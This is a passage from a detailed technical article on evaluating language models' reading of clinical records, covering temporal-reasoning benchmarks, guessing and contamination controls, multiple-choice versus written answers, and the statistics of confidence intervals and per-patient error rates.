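tau = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in reverse order. T₁ is the number of pairs that share a stage in the answer key, and T₂ the number that share a stage in the model's answer. Four symptoms make six pairs. GPT-4.1 put five in the right order and wrongly tied one, so tau is 5 / √(5 × 6) ≈ 0.91. Across all reports, Claude and GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.55 and 0.58, so their failures can't all have been as minor as this one.

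The answer key may account for some of the rest. GPT-4o mini drafted the sequences, and two annotators reviewed them. They agreed with each other 93% of the time, but both had seen the same draft, which probably raised the figure. The team excluded 11% of the reports because the order of events was ambiguous, and some of those it kept may be nearly as unclear.

### Questions that span several admissions

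When a patient is admitted repeatedly, later notes can change the meaning of earlier ones. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests this with the histories of 100 MIMIC patients, who averaged nearly 30 admissions each. An open Qwen model turned the notes from each admission into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. A patient's conversations, joined in date order, average about 74,500 tokens.

Some questions need evidence from one admission, and others need it from at least two. A question that spans admissions may ask how a condition progressed, how two stays differed or how often something recurred. Another model marks the short written answers. The percentages of correct answers to answerable questions were:

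| Model | Evidence in one admission | Evidence in several admissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0 | 23.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 37.2 | 12.9 |

A model reads the same history for both kinds of question, so length can't explain the difference between the columns. General ability doesn't fully explain it either. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen did better than the 27-billion one and GPT-5.1 on questions across admissions, although both were well ahead of it on single admissions.

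Some of the gap may come from the marking. A question about one stay often has one obvious answer, such as the reason for a treatment, whereas there are many reasonable ways to sum up five years of heart failure in the ten words the answer key allows. Reviewers checked about 300 questions and found no faults, but that check doesn't measure how often the marking model rejected good answers that were worded differently from the key.

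*MedLoCoMo* names stale evidence, meaning facts that a later admission has made out of date, as one cause of failure. It doesn't report how many wrong answers came from stale evidence, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a model gave an outdated diagnosis or missed a link between two stays. The benchmark also avoids questions about the exact order of events within a stay, because many source entries have a date but no time. It deliberately favours patients with many admissions, who are a small minority in MIMIC.

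*Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction* (Kruse, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of stale answers, but on a very small scale. An emergency physician reviewed ten pairs of discharge summaries written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among other faults, the summaries still included diagnoses that doctors had since disproved or that were out of date.

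### Does building a timeline first help?

If dating and ordering events are the hard part, it seems sensible to have the model write out a timeline before it answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on four facts about each patient: when symptoms first appeared, the number of episodes, the number of psychiatric hospital stays, and when the latest stay was. In the direct approach, a trained model answered from the summary. In the two-stage approach, one trained model labelled the events and times in each sentence, and another answered from a list of the sentences and their labels.

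The list of dated events helped more with some questions than with others. Mistral's accuracy on the first appearance of symptoms rose from 64.8% to 77.2%, and the other three models improved by 11 to 18 points. Accuracy on the date of the latest stay also improved. But Mistral's accuracy in counting hospital stays hardly changed, and Llama counted them slightly better without the list. The list makes it easy to pick out the earliest or latest event, but counting stays also requires working out which entries describe the same stay. Some models counted every episode of illness as a separate stay.

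Having one model write the list and the answer in a single response didn't work as well. Mistral got 61.4% on first symptoms this way, slightly worse than answering directly. When Chen and colleagues replaced Mistral's labels with the correct human ones, its accuracy on first symptoms fell from 77.2% to 70.2%. The answering model had learned from machine-made labels, so the switch may have caused the drop. Still, the result suggests that many errors come from choosing among the events rather than finding them. For example, one summary dated autism to age 4 and mood symptoms to age 15, and the model sometimes mixed up the two.

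Kruse and colleagues found no benefit from having models list the important events in order before writing parts of a discharge summary. For Mistral's account of the hospital stay, overlap with the doctor's wording fell from 12.3 to 10.0 on a scale of 100. This is a weaker test than the Taiwanese one, because overlap in wording doesn't measure whether the dates are right. The models also had not been trained to list events, and received only the last day or two of the stay, when little was changing. Putting laboratory values and other measurements in random order slightly improved the scores.

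Another approach is to check the timeline and revise it. In the method of He and colleagues, a model proposes a sequence of symptoms and a verifier scores it out of five, based on criteria such as using every symptom once and following the time cues in the text. If the score is below three, the model revises the sequence using the verifier's comments, for up to four rounds.

Each row shows the measured effect of a remedy by comparing the same model with and without it. Scores from different tests aren't comparable.

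| Remedy | Test and model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label events, then answer | First symptoms, Mistral (Chen and colleagues) | 64.8% | 77.2% |
| Label events, then answer | Latest hospital stay, Mistral | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| Label events, then answer | Number of hospital stays, Mistral | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Verify and revise | MedTempo, GPT-4.1 (He and colleagues) | 26.3% | 35.6% |
| Verify and revise | MedTempo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 37.1% |
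| Search for relevant passages | Several admissions, Gemma 3 12B (*MedLoCoMo*) | 22.7% | 27.0% |
| Keep a running memory | Several admissions, Gemma 3 12B | 22.7% | 33.1% |

Most of GPT-4.1's large gain didn't require a verifier. Another version of the method began with a different prompt, and with that prompt GPT-4.1 reached 34.9% on its first attempt. Claude reached 40.4%, its best result in the study, and then got worse as it revised. The verifier often rejected Claude's answer when it was already good, which led Claude to change it. Llama and MedGemma gained six or seven points from the full method, nearly all in the first round and apparently from correcting the format of their answers. A team with limited time should probably improve its first prompt before it builds a verification loop.

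The memory in the last row is a separate store of facts that a program updates as it goes through the patient's history in order. The program can revise time-variant facts, for example by replacing an old dose with a new one, but this raised the score only slightly. *MedLoCoMo* includes a version that can only add facts. On questions that span admissions, Gemma 3 12B answered 33.1% correctly with revision and 31.2% without. Most of the improvement over reading the full history therefore came from something else, perhaps from having less text to read.

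Training can help too. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 1,000 more summaries and used 750 of them to train five open models. On the 52 checked summaries, the score for dating events rose from 0.57 to 0.73 out of 1 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemini's labels contain the mistakes about drugs that patients were already taking, so a model trained on them may learn to repeat them.

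None of these methods uses the dates that hospital computers record automatically. *Text Knows What, Tables Know When* (2026) compares timelines from MIMIC notes with the tables of the same hospital stays, and finds that table entries can improve the dates given to events from the notes. The tables can't replace the notes, because they lack much of what patients report and doctors conclude, such as "pain resolved" or a day of chest pain before admission. Kwon and colleagues also found that tables and notes disagree quite often.

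The hospital's prescribing system is probably the best source for drugs given on the ward, because it normally stores when each order began and ended. It is much less useful for drugs the patient takes at home. For those, the model depends on the letters, and if the last one is six months old, it can be used to determine at most what the patient was taking then.

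## How a model can pick the right option without reading the record

LongHealth gives a model five options for each question, one of them right, whereas a doctor who asks what dose Mrs. Sample received has no list to choose from. A model that misses the passage can still guess, rule out options that make no medical sense, or pick the one that matches what doctors usually do. It may also favour a particular position in the list or have memorised the question during training. A tester can check for each of these, and two teams have probably run some of the checks on LongHealth.

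### Guessing

With five options, a model that guesses at random gets 20% of questions right on average. On 400 questions, that is 80 correct answers, and most attempts would give between 64 and 96.

If a model finds the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score p with m options is

p = k + (1 − k) / m

Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

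A model that gets 320 of the 400 questions right has a p of 0.8, so k is 0.75. It probably found 300 answers and guessed 20 of the other 100 correctly.

The correction lowers weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. In Medmarks, it reduces the large models' LongHealth score from 0.87 to 0.84 and the smallest models' from 0.57 to 0.46. On MedXpertQA, which has about ten options per question, Warner and colleagues report roughly 0.15 for the smallest models. The corrected score is 0.06, so they knew almost none of the answers.

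The formula is accurate only if the model either finds the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can rule out two wrong options whenever it doesn't find the answer will guess right one time in three. If it finds 70% of the answers, it scores 80%, and the formula estimates that it found 75%. The estimate can also be too low, because a model drawn to a plausible wrong option will guess right less often than chance.

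### Clues in the options

A question might ask for Mrs. Sample's potassium at discharge and offer the options 0.4, 4.1, 9.8, 12 and 41 mmol/L. A medical student could answer it without her notes, because no hospital would send a patient home with any of the other four values. If the wrong options were 3.4, 3.7, 4.4 and 4.8, the student would have to read the notes.

An option's form, such as its length, can also suggest that it is correct. People who write exams tend to add detail to the right answer to make sure it is correct, so experienced candidates favour the longest option. Zweiger and colleagues print a LongHealth question about the order of Mrs. Sample's scans in which four of the options list four scans each and the fifth lists ten. The printed question doesn't mark the right answer, so the fifth option may be wrong, but a model that favours long options would still pick it more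 often than chance.

Kim and colleagues tried to remove such clues from their MIMIC questions. They asked reviewers to keep the options similar in length and encouraged wrong options that mention the same drugs or operations as the right one. One of their questions is whether anyone checked a patient for infection after a kidney operation. The right answer is that the incision was clean, dry and intact on the day of discharge. A wrong option describes the same examination but adds a little drainage, which can also be normal after surgery, so medical knowledge doesn't help to choose between the two.

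Distractors that stay close to the right answer can create a new clue, though. Consider these options for a patient's heart drug:

- Bisoprolol 5 mg in the morning
- Bisoprolol 5 mg in the evening
- Bisoprolol 2.5 mg in the morning
- Ramipril 5 mg in the morning
- Ramipril 2.5 mg in the evening

Bisoprolol, 5 mg and the morning each appear three times among the options, so a model can find the right answer by choosing the option that has the most in common with the others. A tester can avoid this by building some distractors around a wrong answer.

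A tester can check whether the options give away the answers by showing the model the options without the question or the record. A score well above 20% means something in the options points to the right one.

### Knowing the usual treatment

A model that has learned the usual dose of polatuzumab vedotin can answer the question about Mrs. Sample's dose without her notes. It may not need the notes for her lymphoma diagnosis either, because in the version of LongHealth that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, each question begins with the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis.

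The obvious control is to ask the questions without the record, but the result depends on what the tester leaves in:

| What the model receives | What could raise its score above 20% |
|---|---|
| Options only | Clues in the options, or memory of the test |
| Question and options, without the diagnosis | Clues, memory, or general medical knowledge |
| Question and options, with the diagnosis | Clues, memory, or knowledge of how doctors treat that disease |

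Zweiger and colleagues ran LongHealth without the record to set a lower limit for judging their compression methods, and plotted the scores. They used three small models, so we can learn little from the results about the models a hospital would consider, which know more medicine and could score higher without the record.

LongHealth's Task 3, which leaves out the patient's notes, comes close to the same control. A tester could take the cases where the model answers instead of abstaining and count how often it picks the option that the missing notes support. If it does so in much more than a fifth of these cases, it isn't guessing at random.

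A good score without the record doesn't mean that the same share of the full score is worthless. Take a model that gets 35% without the record and 85% with it (the numbers are invented). Subtracting one from the other gives 50 points, but the model may have found many of the other answers in the record too. It is fairer to divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(0.85 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.77

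With 0.20 in place of 0.35, this is the correction for guessing again.

A stricter approach is to drop every question that the model can answer without the document. Zweiger and colleagues did this with LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents such as code repositories and tables. They kept 47 questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly with the document and incorrectly without it. When they ran these again, the model scored 17.0% without the document and 72.3% with it, instead of 0% and 100%. Its answers vary from run to run because its words are sampled partly at random, so a tester who filters LongHealth this way should ask each question several times. The remaining questions would also suit only the model used for filtering, since another model may be able to answer some of them without the document.

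Asking the questions without the record measures how well a model can answer without reading, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the record when it has it. To test that, the tester can change facts in the record. Suppose every note about Mrs. Sample is changed to give her dose as 1.4 mg/kg instead of the usual 1.8, and the options include both. A model that relies on the record will choose 1.4, and one that relies on the usual dose will choose 1.8. The change has to be believable, because a good model might reasonably treat a dose of 18 mg/kg as a typing error. Fictional records suit this control well because the tester can publish the altered version along with the original.

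### The order and number of options

Some models tend to choose options in certain positions in a list. If 30% of a test's right answers were at B, a model that always chose B would score 30%. Kim and colleagues spread the right answers about evenly over the five letters, which limits such a model to about 20%. But a tendency to choose B can still decide the answer when a model is otherwise about equally likely to choose either of two options. The tester can detect this by asking each question five times, with the right option in a different position each time, and giving credit only if the model chooses it every time.

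Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, once with the options in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. They report the spread, which is the best score minus the worst. For three models they also repeated M-ARC, the set of 100 exam questions, without changing the order:

| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with the order fixed |
|---|---|---|
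| Grok 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A spread of 0.01 here equals one question. For Grok 4, the order of the options clearly mattered more than ordinary variation between runs. For the other two models, the difference is two or three questions, which could easily be chance. Across the suite, shuffling the options tended to lower the scores of smaller models more than those of larger ones.

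Warner and colleagues probably shuffled the options in LongHealth, since it isn't one of the three tests they list as run only once, but they don't mention it when they discuss option order. Either way, its scores should vary less by chance than those on M-ARC because it has 400 questions.

Another control is to add a wrong option. Medbullets, a set of questions in the style of the later American licensing exams, exists in a version with four options and one with five. The extra option lowers a blind guesser's score from 25% to 20%. A model that knows 60% of the answers guesses on the other 40%, so it should lose only 2 points:

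0.40 × (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.02

If the model loses much more, it must have chosen the new option on some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Warner and colleagues saw large drops for some models, mostly smaller ones, and Grok 4 lost more than the other leading models. They also shuffled the options, so the extra option may not explain the whole loss.

Replacing the right option with "None of the other options" makes a question harder for a model. Anyone who has found 1.8 mg/kg in Mrs. Sample's letter can see that it isn't in the list, but a model that picks the most plausible option will choose one of the wrong doses. When Warner and colleagues let OpenAI's open gpt-oss models reason for longer, scores rose on all but two tests, one of which was Med-HALT's "none of the above" questions. Longer reasoning may not help much when the correct answer is missing from the list, although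 this evidence comes from a single family of models.

In Task 3, the notes are missing, and the added option "Cannot be answered" tests whether a model notices this. It doesn't test whether the model has read the notes, which a model must do to choose "None of the other options" correctly.

### Questions the model has seen before

The simplest check for contamination is to shuffle the options, but this detects only a model that has memorised the letter of the right answer and misses one that remembers the answer's text.

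Altering facts in the record can also show whether a model has memorized the test, if the tester chooses facts that general medical knowledge can't supply. A model that still answers 1.8 mg/kg after the tester changes the dose may have memorized the test or may just have learned the usual dose. A head MRI has no usual date, so if the tester moves the scan from March to May throughout the record and the model still gives the original March date, the answer most likely comes from its training data.

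Another way to check whether a model has seen the answer key is to ask it questions that nobody could answer as written. If it does well on a large number of them, it probably has. A physician working with Warner and colleagues found many such questions in samples from four medical question sets. One, from a set of Indian entrance exam questions, asks for the correct angle of a dental blade, but the text of its four options has been lost, leaving only A, B, C and D. A LongHealth tester could create similar questions by withholding the record and replacing the text of each option with its letter.

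The most direct control for contamination is to write new patient records in the same style as LongHealth's and keep them unpublished. The new cases may be harder than the old ones, but a model trained before LongHealth appeared can help measure the difference. Suppose such a model scores 70% on LongHealth and 68% on the new cases, while a current model scores 92% and 84%. The new cases then seem about 2 points harder, so about 6 points of the current model's 8-point drop may come from contamination. With only a few new patients, differences of this size could also be chance. Few older models are suitable for this comparison, because those based on Llama 2 can't take a whole LongHealth record.

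Neither Warner and colleagues nor Zweiger and colleagues altered LongHealth's records or wrote new cases for it.

### Correct answers marked wrong

A score can also be too low for reasons unrelated to reading. Warner and colleagues found that small models and models with extra medical training were especially likely to ignore instructions about answer format. A strict grading program could therefore make medical training look less useful than it is.

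Empty responses can lower a model's score by a lot. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a Ministral model with 14 billion parameters scored 64% on the 962 questions of EHRNoteQA but returned an empty response to 310 of them. It must have been right on about 94% of the questions it did answer.

Something similar happened when Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a restricted programming tool for a test of medical calculations. With the tools, the open model GLM 4.7 got 219 questions wrong that it had got right without them. In 47% of these cases, the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the model's final message.

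The remedy is simple enough. The tester can report empty and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and read a sample of both.

### Multiple choice compared with written answers

To avoid these problems, the tester could remove the options and have the model write its answer. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Multiple-Choice Accuracy*, call multiple-choice tests unrealistic because doctors in a clinic have no options to choose from. They also describe a test of GPT-4 Vision, now an old model, on medical picture quizzes. The model chose the right option about as often as experts did, but its explanation was flawed in roughly 30% of its correct answers.

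Even so, Yang and colleagues consider multiple choice useful for screening. A model that fails a licensing exam probably isn't worth testing further, much as a medical school wouldn't send a student who failed the exam onto a ward. Grading also takes little effort, and the same answer always gets the same mark.

Written answers need a human expert or another model as judge. Warner and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was far too lenient a judge when it gave numerical scores. They also noticed that some newer judge models can correct poor reference answers. This may be useful in an exam, but it could ruin the control when records have been altered. A model that has learned the usual dose of polatuzumab vedotin might mark 1.4 mg/kg wrong even though the altered record gives that dose.

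Kim and colleagues tested 23 models in both multiple-choice and written formats. For the written version, they used the questions about 200 of their 967 patients, including 1,643 questions about the content of the notes. GPT-5.4 scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. The multiple-choice and written scores had a correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship.

That is good evidence that the two formats rank models similarly, but it says nothing about how high the scores are. If x is a model's multiple-choice score, y its written score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, the correlation is

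r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The formula for r uses only differences from the average, so taking 20 points off every written score would not change it. Three models that scored 90, 80 and 70 with options and 60, 40 and 20 without them would have a perfect correlation of 1.

The actual levels are far apart. All 23 models did worse on the content questions when they had to write the answer. These are some of their scores, in percent, with the multiple-choice score also corrected for guessing:

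| Model | Multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 97 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 92 | 90 | 62 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 91 | 89 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 43 | 29 | 14 |
| Average of all 23 | 81 | 77 | 61 |

Blind guessing explains only about 5 of the 21 points between the two averages. Recognising or eliminating options may account for much of the rest, but the written answers were also marked more strictly. A correct written answer got half marks if it left out a detail the question asked for, and none if it included an invented diagnosis or dose. In multiple choice, a model that is right about the main point can often pick the correct option without supplying every detail. The multiple-choice scores also cover all 967 patients. For these reasons, the gap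 doesn't measure how often models took a shortcut.

The judge may also have affected the results. GPT-5.4 mini, which came from the same company as the judge, lost the fewest points of any model, about 7. Partial credit could raise a model's score too. On questions about where the evidence was in the notes, three of the 23 models scored higher with written answers than with options.

The ranking is less certain among good models. Much of the correlation between scores with and without options comes from the wide range of ability, from 43% to 98%. Among the eight models that scored over 90% in multiple choice, the correlation is only about 0.53, though eight models are too few for a precise figure. GPT-5.4 mini and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model are less than half a point apart with options and 24 points apart without them. A hospital choosing between two models that both score over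 90% in multiple choice shouldn't rely on those scores alone.

A model can still score above zero without the document when the questions have no answer options. Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on QASPER, which asks for short written answers to questions about research papers. The model's F1 score was 0.104 without the paper and 0.444 with it. This F1 score measures word overlap, and a plausible answer will share some words with the right one by chance. A tester who switches to written answers should still ask the questions once without the record.

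LongHealth's extraction questions would be easy to convert to a format without answer options, because many of the answers are presumably short, such as a dose or a date, and a program could check them. The negation and ordering questions would take more work. "Which of these examinations were never performed" makes no sense without a list, and a question about the order of a patient's scans would have to list the scans.

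## From a test score to the chance of reading a whole record correctly

Large models score about 87% on LongHealth. Even if a model earned that score entirely by reading the notes, a hospital would want to know how much the score might change with different patients. It would also want to know how often the model gets every fact about one patient right, which can happen far less than 87% of the time.

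### How precise a score of 87% is

A model that answers 87% of 400 questions correctly might have scored 85% or 90% on another 400 of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of how well the model would do on the whole set, and the standard error measures how uncertain that estimate is. If a model gets a share p of n questions right,

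standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.87 × 0.13 / 400) ≈ 0.017

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured score. Here that is about 3.3 points, so the interval runs from 83.7% to 90.3%. If testers drew new questions many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the whole set.

The difference between two models is less certain than either score. If both models have a standard error of 0.017, the interval for the difference is about 4.7 points either way. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks back to 3.3 points. Even then, LongHealth couldn't reliably separate a model at 87% from one at 85%.

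### Twenty questions about each patient

The formula assumes the questions are independent, but LongHealth has 20 questions about each patient. If one patient's notes are confusing, a model may get several of that patient's questions wrong for the same reason. Ten more questions about the same patient then provide less information than ten questions about new patients.

Researchers who run trials in schools have the same problem, because students in one class tend to resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

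design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of questions per patient and r is the correlation between a model's answers about the same patient. If r is 0, a wrong answer to one question says nothing about the others. If r is 1, the model gets each patient's questions either all right or all wrong. For LongHealth the design effect is 1 + 19r, and the interval widens by its square root:

| r | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent questions | 95% interval around 87% |
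|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | ± 3.3 points |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 205 | ± 4.6 points |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 83 | ± 7.2 points |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | ± 14.7 points |

The last row is the extreme case that *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes for medical surveys. If all the patients at a clinic were identical, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

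Most correlations are between 0 and 0.20, according to the guide for educational research, but they can be higher in reading tests. Miller calculated standard errors with and without the grouping for models from Anthropic, where he works. On DROP, a test with about 16 questions per passage, the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. That implies an r of roughly 0.5, if every passage has the same number of questions. On RACE-H, with three or four questions per passage, the factor was only 1.10, which implies an r of about 0.1. An r of 0.05 could therefore be too low for LongHealth. A tester can check whether a model's errors tend to fall on the same patients.

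The correction for grouping is unreliable when there are few groups. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true scores. The 95% intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time, with or without the correction. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own difficulty did much better. LongHealth has 400 questions but only 20 patients, so a tester should probably use a model like this.

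### Repeated questions and perfect scores

LongHealth's Task 1 produces 2,000 answers, five for each question. These answers still concern the same 400 questions and the same 20 patients, so replacing 400 with 2,000 in the formula would wrongly shrink the interval to 1.5 points either way.

Miller divides the uncertainty into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions and the other from the randomness of the model's answers to a given question. With K answers per question,

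variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

Repeating questions reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Five answers per question would reduce the standard error by about 32%, and no number of repeats could reduce it by more than 42%. If a model gives the same answer every time, repeats don't reduce the standard error. Repeats are still worthwhile in LongHealth because they average out the effect of document order, but finding out how the model would do on other patients requires testing it on more patients.

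If a model gets all 400 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval. For a score of 87%, the Wilson interval is 83.3% to 89.9%, almost the same as the usual formula gives. For a perfect score on 400 independent questions, the Wilson interval is 99.0% to 100%.

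If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it makes no errors in 400 independent questions is (1 − e)^400, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/400, or 0.75%. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how they use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. If a hospital asked a model 10,000 questions a month, an error rate of 0.75% would mean 75 wrong answers.

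The limit is much looser for whole patients. If a model makes no errors on any of 20 patients, the same calculation gives (1 − e)^20 = 0.05, so e is about 14%. A model with a perfect LongHealth score could still make at least one mistake on about one patient in seven when asked a similar set of questions about each.

### How errors add up

A doctor taking over a patient's care relies on many facts at once. If a model gets each fact right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets k facts right is p^k. At 95% per fact, it gets 20 facts all right only 36% of the time:

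0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

A model that is 87% accurate on each fact has a 6% chance of getting all 20 right. To have a 95% chance, it would need to be 99.7% accurate on each.

Real errors may not be independent, in which case the average score doesn't determine how many records are free of errors. Suppose a model gets 100 facts wrong out of 2,000, with 20 facts for each of 100 patients. The number of perfect records would be 95 if all the errors fell on five patients, and zero if each patient had exactly one error. Independent errors would leave about 36 perfect records. The statistical model that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped questions gives about 49 if errors in the same record have a correlation of 0.05. This kind of correlation leaves more records without an error, but it also makes the average score less precise.

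### Errors per question and errors per patient

Kim and colleagues report EHRNote-ChatQA scores both per question and per patient, so their results show how errors add up in practice. They began with 1,000 MIMIC patients, split into five groups of 200 with one, two, three, four or five discharge summaries each. Three physicians and a nurse helped them write 80 templates for the kinds of questions clinicians ask one after another, in eight categories such as diagnosis, medication and discharge plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions about each patient using the templates as examples. Twelve medical experts then spent three weeks checking every question, and the team dropped 33 patients.

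The remaining 967 patients have 16,072 questions. Half are content questions, about what happened to the patient. Each is followed by a second question, in which the model has to choose which sections of which notes contain the evidence for its answer. This gives about 8.3 pairs of questions per patient. The model receives all the patient's notes with the first question, and its earlier answers stay in the context. Some later questions depend on these answers, such as whether there were complications "during that admission".

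This table compares the share of patients on whom a model made no errors with the share expected if errors were independent. All figures are percentages.

| Model | What has to be right | Per question or pair | Every one for a patient, predicted | Every one for a patient, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Content | 98.3 | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Content and source | 87.4 | 32.6 | 38.5 |
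| Gemini 3 Flash | Content | 97.9 | 83.9 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Content and source | 91.7 | 48.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Content | 95.9 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Content and source | 76.5 | 10.8 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Content | 87.4 | 32.7 | 37.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Content | 87.2 | 32.0 | 28.4 |

GPT-5.4 answered 98.28% of the content questions correctly and made no content error on 87.49% of patients, close to the predicted 86.6%. With about eight questions per patient, an error rate below 2% per question left one patient in eight with at least one wrong answer. When the source also had to be right, GPT-5.4 got 87.39% of the pairs of answer and source right, but it got every pair right for only 38.47% of patients.

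Most of the models in the table did slightly better than they would have if their errors were independent, because the errors tended to fall on the same patients. Ministral did worse because its empty responses, which also lowered its EHRNoteQA score, came at the first question about a patient and so spread its errors over many patients. The DeepSeek model had almost the same accuracy per question, but its share of patients with no content errors was nearly 9 points higher.

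With 967 patients, the figure of 38.47% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. LongHealth has only 20 records, so a similar figure from it would be much less precise. If a model read half of them without an error, the margin would be about 22 points either way.

### Right answers with the wrong source

All 24 models chose the right source less often than the right answer, by 22 points on average. The gap was 9.9 points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Gemini 3 Flash and 38.2 for a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 chose the right answer slightly more often than Gemini but the right source almost 5 points less often, so a hospital that wants doctors to check the answers might prefer Gemini.

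Some of these errors wouldn't matter much to a doctor. The right option is the smallest set of sections that fully supports the answer, and some wrong options contain that set plus an unnecessary section. For the patient whose incision was clean after a kidney operation, the right source is the Brief Hospital Course. One wrong option adds the Physical Exam, which also describes the incision but doesn't explicitly rule out infection. A doctor who looked up both sections would still find the evidence. Citing only the Physical Exam would be a more serious error, because that section doesn't support the whole answer.

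A correct source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. GPT-5.4 chose the right source for 88.38% of the questions but got both the source and the answer right for only 87.39%. The difference implies that it chose the right source in about 80 of the 138 cases where its content answer was wrong. In those cases, a doctor who looked up the reference would have found the passage that corrects the mistake.

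### Follow-up questions and additional notes

One wrong answer may lead to another. Averaged over the 24 models, accuracy on a content question was 83.33% when the previous content answer was right and 74.94% when it was wrong. Every model was more accurate after a right answer. Kim and colleagues encouraged this pattern by making some wrong options consistent with earlier mistakes. For example, a model that wrongly answered that a patient had a urinary infection would later see an option about a repeat urine test to check that the infection had cleared.

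They interpret the gap as errors carrying over from one question to the next. But some patients' notes are harder to read, which would produce wrong answers in a row even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones. A tester could separate the two explanations by replacing each wrong answer with the right one before asking the next question. Any gap that remained would come from the difficulty of the notes.

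The gap also gives a rough estimate of r. If accuracy is about the same at each step, the difference between the two percentages equals the correlation between neighbouring answers, which is about 0.08. If r were 0.08 for LongHealth, the interval around a score of 87% would be 5.3 points either way. The true r could be lower, because LongHealth's questions don't build on each other.

Accuracy also fell for 23 of the 24 models as the number of notes rose. The average drop between patients with one discharge summary and patients with five was 8.9 points for content, 5.5 for sources and 8.7 for both together. Kim and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the texts were longer and the models had to combine several admissions. The questions also changed, since those about patients with several summaries included comparisons between admissions.

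Patients with five summaries also had more content questions, about 9.4 each, compared with 5.9 for patients with one summary. More questions alone lower the chance of a perfect result. A model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would answer every question correctly for 74% of the patients with one summary and 62% of those with five.

Small models seem to have the most trouble with a series of questions. Those with fewer than 27 billion parameters scored about 10 points lower on EHRNote-ChatQA than on EHRNoteQA, which asks single questions about discharge summaries. Larger models did about equally well on both. Extra medical training didn't help MedGemma 27B, which answered 88.1% of the content questions correctly, compared with 89.9% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B.

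Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all the records come from one hospital system, that the test leaves out other documents such as nursing notes and radiology reports, and that only one expert checked each patient's questions. Having only one checker matters most for the sources. Of the options marked as right, the experts had to correct 5.3% for sources but only 1.3% for content. Some mistakes probably remain in the answer key, and they would make every model look worse. The test also has equal numbers of patients with one, two, three, four and five summaries, which doesn't match the mix in an ordinary hospital.

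### Weighting errors by harm

An average also gives every error the same weight, however serious it is. On a test of 400 questions, a model loses a quarter of a percentage point for missing a patient's penicillin allergy, which could kill the patient, and the same amount for giving the wrong month for an old scan, which will usually do no harm.

A tester could ask clinicians to rate how harmful each mistake would be. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists several existing scales. Some grade the harm a patient suffered, while the Dean and Barber scale for medication errors grades potential harm when nobody knows the outcome. Fictional patients have no outcomes, so a tester can rate only potential harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians applied the World Health Organization's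 classes (none, mild, moderate, severe and death) to wrong recommendations and gave a short reason for each rating.

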